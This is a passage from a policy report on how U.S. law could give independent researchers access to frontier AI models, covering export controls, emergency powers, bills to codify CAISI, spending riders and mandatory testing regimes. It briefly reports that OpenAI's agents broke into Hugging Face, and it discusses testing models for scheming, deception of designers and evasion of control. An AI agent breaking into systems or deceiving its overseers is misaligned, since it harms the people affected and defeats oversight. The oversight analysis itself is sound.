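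Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the June 12 letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models. He acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the decision, but said "is informed" letters do not require such a review. He presented the June executive order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing, as the current framework.

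Then a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers now knew it could use them against a company that skipped the order's procedure. This reply supports the critics more than it rebuts them, because it is hard to call a procedure voluntary when developers know they could be penalized for skipping it.

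In June and July the government issued a formal order to one company and made a request to another. Calling this a "licensing system" overstates it, because a licensing system has criteria, an application and a decision that an applicant can contest. The request was not a legal rule, even though the press reported that OpenAI had a green light. A developer that ignored the process would break no law until Commerce sent it a letter.

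The two sides agree on some points. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process.

### Blocking a model is different from testing it

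The power to block a release lets a government restrict who can have a model, but it does not give inspectors access to it. The June 12 letter restricted who could use two Anthropic models without requiring the company to open either one to officials for testing. When members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which tests Anthropic's models under a voluntary agreement.

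The enforcement section of U.S. export law gives the Commerce Department inspection powers. Commerce may demand records and "any other information" from anyone subject to the statute. It may also inspect, search or seize controlled items "in any form", and conduct inspections before it grants a licence. On paper, these powers could reach a model on a server, subject to the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. But Commerce may use them only to enforce the export statute. An inspector could check whether foreign users had accessed a controlled model, or whether its safeguards worked as a licence application claimed, but could not study why models deceive their users. The case for inspecting a model would also be weaker once Commerce had lifted the licence requirement, as it did for Mythos and Fable within 18 days.

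A blocking power is more useful as a bargaining tool. A company whose best products are offline, and whose foreign engineers cannot lawfully use them, will agree to a lot. Anthropic's reported commitments covered monitoring, disclosure and release plans, but none concerned outside researchers. Commerce could ask for a research access program next time, but the program would depend on the threat of another shutdown.

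Shutdowns also hurt the people a clearinghouse is meant to serve. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the June order because it hampered their defensive work. A university team halfway through a three-month study would have lost access to its model overnight.

### Emergency powers and industry studies

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency that arises wholly or in substantial part abroad. The 2023 executive order used IEEPA to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who might train powerful models. The detailed rule, which Commerce proposed in January 2024, sought the cloud companies' records. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a president could go further and require American developers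 to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

Such a requirement could lead to real tests of models bound for foreign markets. It would help little with the university team's unreleased model, which nobody has offered to foreign customers. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether this covers weights or a model's replies. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

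Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the most drastic of these powers and the least likely to matter. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president may close, use or take control of radio stations and of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigation aids beyond five miles. Congress wrote this for radio, but the definition of a device might cover data center servers. Nobody has ever used this power, according to the survey, and a court might well refuse to apply it to AI. Even if a court did apply it, control of a server would not clearly include a right to study the model stored there, and even less clearly a right to invite academics to study it.

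Under section 6(b) of its founding act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require companies to hand over confidential business information for a study of their industry, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. This power also covers information, not access to the model itself. The FTC has brought outsiders into companies through settlements in data security cases, which usually required independent audits. But it first had to accuse the company of unfair or deceptive conduct, and the auditors checked compliance with the settlement rather than pursuing their own research questions.

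### What could the university team see?

If the government won the argument over "property" and used the DPA to examine an unreleased model, or if Commerce inspected one under export law, the university team would face that statute's confidentiality rules.

| Who wants the information | DPA, section 705 | Export control statute |
|---|---|---|
| A federal clearinghouse with no enforcement role | No express permission | Case by case |
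| A congressional committee | No express rule | On request from its chair or senior minority member |
| The university team, or the public | Only if the president finds that secrecy would be contrary to the national defense | Only if the commerce secretary finds release to be in the national interest |

The DPA's confidentiality rule applies whenever the president considers the information confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment, and a developer would certainly ask. An official who willfully disclosed the information without a presidential finding that allows disclosure could go to prison for up to a year. The president could perhaps make that finding for a study of models that the armed forces use, but it would be harder to justify for general research on how models behave after retraining.

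The export statute is more flexible about sharing information within government. A clearinghouse in a federal agency could receive licensing or enforcement information if Commerce agreed in each case. Outside government, the information stays secret unless its release is in the national interest. The statute has no procedure for sharing it with a few academics under a confidentiality agreement, which is the main thing a clearinghouse would need to do.

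Hiring the researchers might get around the problem. Section 703 of the DPA lets agencies recruit people outside the normal civil service rules and pay them more, so the government could employ the team for three months and treat its members as insiders. But they would then be working on the government's questions, and their results would probably still count as information obtained under section 705, so they would need the president's finding before publishing.

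## What would an agency charter and a budget provide?

An agency charter and a budget would give a clearinghouse staff, money and a defined job, but they wouldn't give it access to models. Four current proposals in Congress would establish CAISI in law. Under all four, testing would require the developer's consent, and none would let independent researchers apply for access to an unreleased model. Congress could also act through a spending law, which is easier to pass because the government needs one every year, but most of its provisions would lapse at the end of the fiscal year.

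### What a statute adds to an office

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute without an act of Congress and later remade it the same way. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made the center the AI industry's main contact in the federal government and also gave it the job of resisting burdensome foreign rules on American technology. Voluntary testing continued, with a focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Congress has never formally authorised the center, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, so the administration did not need congressional approval for Lutnick's changes or for renaming the office again in 2026.

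An enabling statute is the law that creates an office and lists its functions. A cabinet secretary cannot abolish an office that Congress has ordered the department to maintain, or drop a function that the statute makes compulsory. The statute can also give the office its own powers to sign agreements, charge fees and pay more than normal civil service rates. Higher pay would help the office compete with AI companies for staff. NIST already has a temporary power to hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual rules, but a clearinghouse would have to share those places with the rest of the agency.

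Courts can enforce a statutory duty if Congress words it precisely. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge order an agency to do something it has unlawfully failed to do. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific actions that the law requires. If a statute required the clearinghouse to decide every application within 45 days, the university team could sue over a missed deadline, but not over a general duty to "support research".

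A charter does not guarantee influence, though. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center tested Anthropic's model days before the June 2026 export controls, but that its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision to impose them. The article attributes the decision mainly to a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president. A statute could have required the Commerce Department to consult the center, but the department would still have been free to disagree with its findings.

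### Bills that would codify CAISI

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has gone further than any other proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, lists the vote as 29 to 0 and shows no later step. The bill will expire unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

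Earlier in June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had published a broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would also override many state AI laws. Transformer reports that most Democrats found the override too sweeping, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), from April, would give the center a smaller role.

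| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | American Leadership in AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised funding | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | $10 million for 2027 |
| Expires after | 5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Access to models | By voluntary agreement | Voluntary, though large developers must hire licensed auditors | No company has to share data |
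| Role for academics | Consultation | Consultation and possible work in testbeds | Seats in a consortium |
| Company information | Public only with the company's consent | Public only with the company's consent | No government may use it to regulate the company |

The Senate's counterpart is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced in February. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), CAISI would write voluntary standards and help companies use AI securely. NIST, the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and private partners would build testbeds where companies could examine their own systems. Academics might work in these testbeds too, but the senators' summary doesn't mention any requirement that developers bring a model to them.

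The funding figures are only authorisations, which permit Congress to appropriate money later. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that he proposed $100 million in committee and then withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to the House Appropriations Committee's procedural limit on how much a bill could authorise. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid experts, who could each earn as much as the vice president.

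The Great American draft has no such cap and, more usefully for a clearinghouse, would let the center charge fees to large developers and licensed auditors. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account that the center could spend from without waiting for an annual appropriation. They could cover the full cost of the center's statutory work but not exceed it. A clearinghouse with that power could keep operating in a year when appropriations fell short, provided Congress listed research access among the functions the fees may pay for.

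### Would codification have changed anything in 2026?

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) directs the center to set up a process for voluntary evaluations and denies it any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement power. The bill would have prevented an administration from closing the center, but the White House did not close it in 2026. The bill sets no fixed term for the director, so the White House could still have removed the center's new chief within days, as it did in April. The director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, so the June order to pause public reports would probably have been lawful too.

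The bill contains one opening for outside researchers. The center may sign an evaluation agreement with a "covered entity", which the bill defines as an organisation that has shown it can "develop or evaluate" a covered AI system. A university laboratory with a record of testing such systems could argue that it qualifies. The director might then sign an agreement with the university as well as the developer. This would give the university team an official role, but the evaluation would have to concern risks to national or economic security, and the developer would still have to supply the model.

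Publication would be harder, because under H.R. 9363 information that a covered entity gives the center may not become public without that entity's consent, and the clause has no time limit. The center may publish its own evaluations, so the bill apparently distinguishes between what a company hands over and what testers discover. A paper on a model's internal states would fall between the two, because researchers would have made the discovery by examining something the company supplied. A developer could use the clause to block the parts of the paper it disliked. The Great American draft has nearly the same clause.

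The House bill also lets the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries such as China. It has no equivalent provision for American universities. The bill might not forbid confidential disclosure to a university, since that would not make the information "public", but cautious government lawyers would want clearer permission.

The Great American draft would go further for maintainers of important open-source software, making them eligible for money to find and fix flaws through controlled access to selected frontier models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Congress could copy this arrangement for researchers, but it would provide funding without requiring any developer to accept the recipients as users. The draft would also remove a small obstacle to research access.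 A developer would have to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new model, but the definition excludes giving the model to a third party for assessment, so the university team's access would not require a report.

Lieu's bill is the most explicit about consent. It cannot be read as requiring a private company to share data, including proprietary information, with the center or its consortium. But it protects honest research better than the other two bills, because staff, consortium members and students could report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously.

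### Britain's unfinished plan

Britain's government promised in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative program, to impose requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he planned to make developers' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and to turn what was then called the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length public body. Ministers then delayed the legislation, and the institute still relies on developers' consent.

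A binding testing commitment would have given the institute the power that CAISI lacks, but it might not have helped academics, because Kyle's proposal concerned access for the government's own testers. A private member's bill that Lord Holmes reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025 came closer to independent scrutiny. It would create an AI Authority and require businesses that develop or use AI to admit independent auditors accredited by the authority. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support, and the auditors would be checking companies' systems rather than researching questions of their own.

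The British institute has done well without a statute largely because it has money. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Transformer's figure for CAISI in 2026 is about $15 million, which includes $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. The difference may partly reflect what each office chose to disclose, but it suggests that a clearinghouse with a large budget and no powers could be more useful than one with a statute and 15 experts.

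### Inside an agency or outside it?

Placing the clearinghouse inside NIST would be quickest, because NIST can already sign cooperative research agreements and its testers have relationships with five developers. If a president created a separate agency by executive order, 31 U.S.C. 1347 would bar it from drawing on other agencies' funds after its first year unless Congress specifically funded or authorised it. An office in NIST would avoid that problem but would still be exposed to political control.

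A federally funded research and development center, which meets a long-term research need for a sponsoring agency, could provide some distance. NIST has sponsored one for cybersecurity since 2014, which the nonprofit MITRE runs. Under section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, such a center gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government and supplier data, "including sensitive and proprietary data", and may also use government staff and facilities. In return, it must work objectively and independently in the public interest, be free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

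The regulation governs the relationship between the agency and the center. It does not give the center a right to enter a developer's offices, and a developer that sells nothing to the government may not be a "supplier". In practice, the center would see what the agency has already obtained, under the same confidentiality terms. If CAISI's agreement with a developer forbade sharing the model with contractors, the regulation alone would not override that restriction.

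The main benefit for the university team would be lawful access to frontier models. A research center could take on the three academics as subcontractors or visiting staff, give them secure computers and supervise their sessions, without making them federal employees. The sponsor would still control project selection and perhaps publication. The agency must review a sponsoring agreement within five years, which makes it more stable than annual White House guidance but not permanent.

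Congress could instead support a private nonprofit with several funders. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which receives money from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, is an example. In the 1990s, industry groups wanted to check a Harvard study that linked air pollution to early deaths, but Harvard had promised participants confidentiality. The institute chose an independent team, and Harvard gave that team the data. The team's reanalysis, which the institute published in 2000, largely confirmed the original findings. This is close to what a clearinghouse would do, but Harvard agreed to cooperate and had a reputation to defend. A frontier developer under no such pressure could decline, and the Constitution limits how far Congress could let a private body give orders to companies without an agency's supervision.

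The best combination is probably a small statutory office that decides which researchers to admit and a research center that hosts them. The office would answer to Congress for its decisions, and the center would have the laboratories and a professional interest in rigorous work.

### Putting access into a spending law

An appropriations rider is a provision in a spending law that directs, limits or conditions what an agency may do. A limitation begins with words such as "none of the funds" and cuts off money for a particular purpose. An earmark reserves part of an appropriation. Some riders give an official a new instruction. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) produced a draft 2027 bill in November for the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies. It would require the commerce secretary to charge other agencies for radio spectrum management "notwithstanding"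 an existing provision of the U.S. Code.

Riders in funding bills can change what agencies do. DaylightGov's *2026 Funding Bill for Commerce, Justice, and Science Agencies* lists several in the Senate's bill, including limits on NASA's work with China and protection for state medical marijuana programs. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that an earlier version of the marijuana rider barred the Justice Department from spending money to prosecute people who had fully complied with their state's law. The court warned that Congress could restore the money at any time and that prosecutions could then resume.

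Both chambers have rules against legislating in spending bills. House Rule XXI bars provisions in a general appropriations bill that change existing law or fund something no law authorises. A provision that only limits the use of funds is acceptable if it does not give officials new duties. Senate Rule XVI restricts general legislation in spending bills and requires the appropriations committee to identify items that do not carry out existing law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* has a section for identifying such items. Funding for a clearinghouse would be easier to defend if a bill like H.R. 9363 had already passed.

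These rules constrain Congress only weakly. They apply only if a member objects, the House often waives them before debate, and House precedents do not treat a stopgap measure as a general appropriations bill. Once the president has signed the law, a company could not get a court to strike down a provision merely because Congress broke its own procedural rules.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992) that Congress can change other laws through a spending act "as long as it does so clearly". Environmental groups had filed two lawsuits to stop logging in forests where the northern spotted owl lived. Congress then wrote into a 1990 spending act that managing the forests under certain new rules would satisfy the statutes at issue, and it named both lawsuits. The Court upheld the provision because Congress had changed the law itself and had not told judges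 how to apply the old one.

A clear rider could therefore, in principle, require developers to give researchers access. Courts are especially reluctant to find that a spending law has implicitly repealed an earlier statute, so a rider that overrode the confidentiality provisions protecting company information would have to do so explicitly.

### Why the wording and the date matter

The purpose statute, 31 U.S.C. 1301, also requires agencies to spend appropriated money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it. An expense does not need its own line in the appropriation if it is logically connected to an authorised purpose and no other law forbids it or provides separate funding for it. NIST could probably use its research money for a secure computing room where academics test models, since AI measurement is already one of its functions. It would have more trouble justifying a legal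 team to sue developers for access.

CAISI's current budget shows how loosely Congress can direct money. President Trump signed the 2026 spending act on January 23, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The sum for CAISI appears in the accompanying explanatory statement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million is for expanding that work through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, the Commerce Department could give CAISI $2 million and remain within the wording.

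Even a firmer figure in that statement might not bind the department in court. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had closed a regional program for disabled children funded from a lump-sum appropriation. Committee reports had mentioned the program for years, but the appropriations acts had not. A unanimous Supreme Court held that courts could not review the closure under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the agency decides how to divide a lump sum. Committees' stated expectations about how an agency will spend the money create no legal duty.

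Section 4 of the 2026 act gives the explanatory statement "the same effect" on allocating funds as the statement that normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. This raises the statement's political status but does not make every sentence in it a legal requirement. Other provisions of the act limit the department's discretion by restricting the movement of money between programs and requiring agencies to notify the appropriations committees. But if a sentence in the statement led a university to expect a research access program, the university could not sue for one.

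Committee reports still give agencies orders. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) records that the House committee's report for 2027 "directs" the National Science Foundation to pause new policies on public access to research. Agencies usually comply, since the same committee will write their next budget, but not always promptly. In its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report*, the House Appropriations Committee complains that it has not received the quarterly briefings that the 2026 statement required from the federal weather and oceans agency. When even a briefing can be months late, a developer's competitors and critics should not expect a clearinghouse to appear because a report encouraged it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) urged House appropriators to fund NIST's AI testing fully, which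 would matter much more in the act than in the report.

The other weakness of the spending route is that its provisions are usually temporary. An appropriation normally lasts one fiscal year, and a rider expires with it unless Congress uses a word such as "hereafter" to make it permanent. Congress can keep particular money available for longer, as the Senate's draft does for several Commerce offices until September 2028. It can also renew a rider every year, as it has done with the NASA restriction since 2011, but opponents get a new chance to remove the rider each autumn.

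Agencies began fiscal year 2027 under a stopgap law that the president signed in September, and such laws ordinarily bar agencies from starting activities they could not fund the year before. Unless Congress makes an exception, a clearinghouse would have to wait for the full 2027 spending act, which the House and Senate had not agreed on by early December 2026.

### Attaching access to grants, computing time and purchases

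Congress might have more success by offering developers something they want. Grants are the least promising option, because most go to universities, which cannot provide access to models they do not own. A grant could still pay the team's salaries.

The government has more influence over developers when it supplies their computing time. The Energy Department already lets researchers use its supercomputers for free if they intend to publish, and charges those who keep their results private. It could similarly require any developer that trains a model on its machines to give outside researchers access to the model afterwards. The department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. But the leading developers train their flagship models mostly in private data centers, so this condition would not cover the models that the university team most wants to study.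 The House Science Committee has approved a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The bill would give academics computing power but no right of access to anyone's model.

Government purchases matter more to developers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1, which suggests that they value government customers for more than the immediate revenue. The government already sets terms for the models it buys. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". But the order also directs officials to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable, and it lets vendors show compliance with documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Making access a condition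 of purchase would require reversing that policy.

A president who tried this alone would also risk a lawsuit. Federal law favours buying commercial products on ordinary commercial terms, and the president must use the general power over purchasing to promote economy and efficiency. Several appeals courts upheld injunctions against President Biden's 2021 requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, partly because they doubted that this power extended that far. The government could plausibly argue that it needs independent testing of a model it is about to buy, but it would struggle to explain how a three-month academic study of an unreleased model makes today's purchases cheaper or more reliable. An act of Congress would remove most of that difficulty.

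The First Amendment also limits the conditions Congress can attach to funding. In 2003 Congress required recipients of money for fighting HIV abroad to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), a case brought by American aid groups, the Supreme Court struck down the condition. The Court reasoned that Congress may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control speech outside the funded program. The condition would have required the groups to adopt the government's view as their own, including in work they paid for themselves.

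For a clearinghouse, an access condition would be safest if it covered only the model that the government buys or helps to train. The Justice Department, for example, could require a developer that sells it a model to let researchers examine that model. The condition would look much more like the one the Court rejected in 2013 if a small contract required the developer to open everything it was building, or if a clause made the developer endorse the researchers' conclusions. The comparison is imperfect because letting somebody test a model is not obviously speech, and a court might accept a broader access condition than the 2013 case suggests.

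### A charter clause and a rider for the test case

A charter written for the university team might run as follows in outline.

1. The commerce secretary shall maintain an Office of Frontier Model Research Access within NIST. The secretary may remove its director only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons.
2. The office shall publish its criteria and decide each application from a university or nonprofit within 45 days, with written reasons.
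3. For each approved project, the office shall seek the developer's agreement to at least three months' access, including the ability to alter the model and read its internal states. It may use cooperative research agreements and a federally funded research center.
4. Researchers may publish after a security review of no more than 30 days. The office may withhold only model weights, trade secrets and details that would materially help an attacker.
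5. The office shall publish the name of any developer that refuses an approved project, and the reasons the developer gives.
6. Congress authorises $30 million a year, available until spent, and allows the office to charge developers reasonable fees.

The second item gives the team a decision it can challenge in court, and the fourth puts it in a much better position than the consent clause in H.R. 9363 does. If Congress passed both provisions, it would have to say which one prevails. The third item still depends on the developer, which can refuse and accept a little bad publicity under the fifth item. The sixth item authorises money but does not supply it, so the office's opening budget would depend on the next spending act.

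A rider could supply the money and put some pressure on the developer:

> Of the amounts made available for NIST, not less than $15,000,000, to remain available until September 30, 2028, shall be for arranging independent research access to frontier models: *Provided*, That none of the funds made available by this Act may be used to buy a frontier model from a developer that has not agreed to give reasonable access to that model under the program.

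NIST could not rely on *Lincoln v. Vigil* to spend the $15 million on something else, because the sum is in the act. The purchase condition has a partial precedent in the Senate's 2026 bill, which DaylightGov found would require agencies to carry out cybersecurity checks before buying risky computer systems. A House member could still object that the rider gives officials the new job of judging what "reasonable access" means, so its sponsors would need a waiver.

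The condition would cover only the agencies that this act funds, such as the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The Pentagon buys under a different act, so a developer could give up these smaller customers and keep selling to the Pentagon. Congress could prevent this by writing the condition to cover funds in "this or any other Act", as it does for some government-wide rules. Because the condition concerns models that agencies buy, a developer could also give access to a finished product without giving access to an unreleased model.

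The rider also has no application procedure, no deadline for decisions and no right to publish. If it took effect in the 2027 spending act and the team started work in August 2027, the money for the project would last into the following year, but the ban on buying from uncooperative developers would end on September 30, halfway through the three-month project.

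## Can access be made a condition of building or releasing a model?

Congress could make access to a frontier model a condition of building or releasing it. Several bills would do so in some form, but none has become law. The two that set out an access duty in the most detail differ on who would do the testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make the largest developers open their systems to a government-licensed private verifier. Neither bill would let an independent researcher apply for access.

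### How a threshold triggers a duty

Developers need to know whether a law covers them before they start building a model. Lawmakers have therefore mostly based coverage on the amount of computation used in training, which developers have to plan and pay for in advance. The most sensible test would be what the model can do, but nobody knows that until the model exists. Both bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations (individual calculations), and the EU sets it at a tenth of that.

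As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate the number by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, then multiplying by six. A model with a trillion parameters therefore reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^26. The training would take about a month on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their full speed, so a developer would not cross this threshold by accident.

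A threshold based only on computation would put a start-up under the same duties as Google, so the FRONTIER Act adds tests of revenue and AI spending. It measures both over the previous 36 months and includes a company's affiliates. Companies in each of the Act's tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
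| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | A licensed verifier with continuing access |

Only the registration duty is literally a condition of building a model. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $10,000 a day.

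### How thresholds go out of date

As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations with models that are no longer remarkable, and the law will cover developers it was never meant for. Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because they let developers build equally capable models while staying below the threshold. If methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10^26 model with an eighth of the computation. A developer could also stay below the threshold by distilling a larger model into a smaller one, or by letting a model reason for longer before answering, which improves results without extra training.

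The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that a developer adds to an earlier model. Its rule for updating the thresholds is harder to defend. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review them at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but that would take another act of Congress.

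Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a broader or narrower definition. It would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. In California, legislators also make the final decision. The state's technology department must review the definitions in California's law every year from 2027 and advise the legislature.

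A company has to meet both money tests, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion on a powerful model, used it only in-house and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. No verifier would examine it, although outsiders have particular reason to worry about a model that only its maker can use.

*Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes defining frontier models by capability as well as training volume, which seems more durable than using training volume alone. A low compute threshold could flag a model for a short capability test, and the result could decide whether the heavier duties apply. But a developer would not know its full obligations until late in training.

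### Government testing under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The bill would give the energy secretary 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has more practice than the Commerce Department in handling dangerous secrets. The program would offer standardized, classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. It would test for loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", which the bill defines as a system deceiving its designers or operators.

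Every developer above the threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needs, which may include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training. The secretary would not have to argue that weights are "property" open to inspection, as an official relying on the Defense Production Act would. The duty applies once a developer takes steps to begin a training run, so it would cover the unreleased model that the university team wants to study.

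A developer that does not comply may not deploy its model, meaning it may not give access to anyone outside its custody. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The bill has no revenue test, so a nonprofit that trained such a model would face the same minimum fine as Google.

The university team might itself count as a "developer", because the definition includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, and the team plans to retrain one. The team could argue that an experiment is not commerce, but the minimum fine is $1 million a day, so the university's lawyers would want an explicit exemption.

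The team could get access only through a clause under which the department must facilitate independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible". These assessments would be classified. The team could perhaps get clearances, work as a contractor and see more of the model than anyone outside the company has, but it could publish little of what it learned. The program's test reports go to the participating companies and its yearly plan goes to Congress, and the bill does not require public versions.

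The bill also leaves out much of what a working program needs. It authorises no money, gives developers no procedure for contesting a demand, and has no rule for protecting the weights of several rival companies when they are held in one place. Congress could add these provisions. Some developers would probably object more to a clause that tells the department to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

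### Private verification under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organizations, or IVOs. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, staff and proposed subcontractors. Each very large developer would have to hire a licensed verifier. This duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on the work, so if no suitable organisation applied, the duty would never begin.

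The verifier judges whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and corrective measures keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, which leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment.

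At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to give its opinion on whether the developer's response is enough.

Section 5(e) requires a very large developer to give its verifier timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and all other information reasonably necessary for the verifier's work. That work includes risks from models used only internally, so the developer could not refuse access because a model is unreleased. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information. The verifier must describe any material limit on its access in the report.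 The yearly auditor of a developer that is large but not very large has weaker access rights, because the developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

The depth of access is less clear, because section 5(e) does not mention model weights or a right to alter the model. A developer's lawyer would argue that Congress left weights out deliberately, since section 9 of the same bill lists "model weights, training data, source code" among the things that states may not demand for evaluations. Courts take such contrasts seriously, but the words "all other information" are broad, and a verifier would probably win the right to read the weights. The right to retrain the model would be harder to win, because retraining is an experiment rather than information. The best argument for it is the practical one that a verifier can hardly judge whether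 safety training is robust without trying to undo it. The Under Secretary could settle the matter in the rules on minimum requirements for assessments.

Section 5(h) lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check that a developer has fixed a problem, or follow up on a significant change in risk, including after a critical safety incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the three outside researchers needed OpenAI's invitation and agreed to its list of questions. Under section 5(h), the Commerce Department could have ordered an examination. But the section gives nobody outside the government a way to request one, so a university with evidence of a problem could only write to the Under Secretary, with no guarantee of an assessment.

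This bill requires large developers to give access but doesn't make access a condition of release, so a developer that shut out its verifier could still put its model on sale. Sexton criticises the bill because it requires nobody, inside or outside government, to decide before a launch whether to block the model. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days, followed by renewable 90-day orders.

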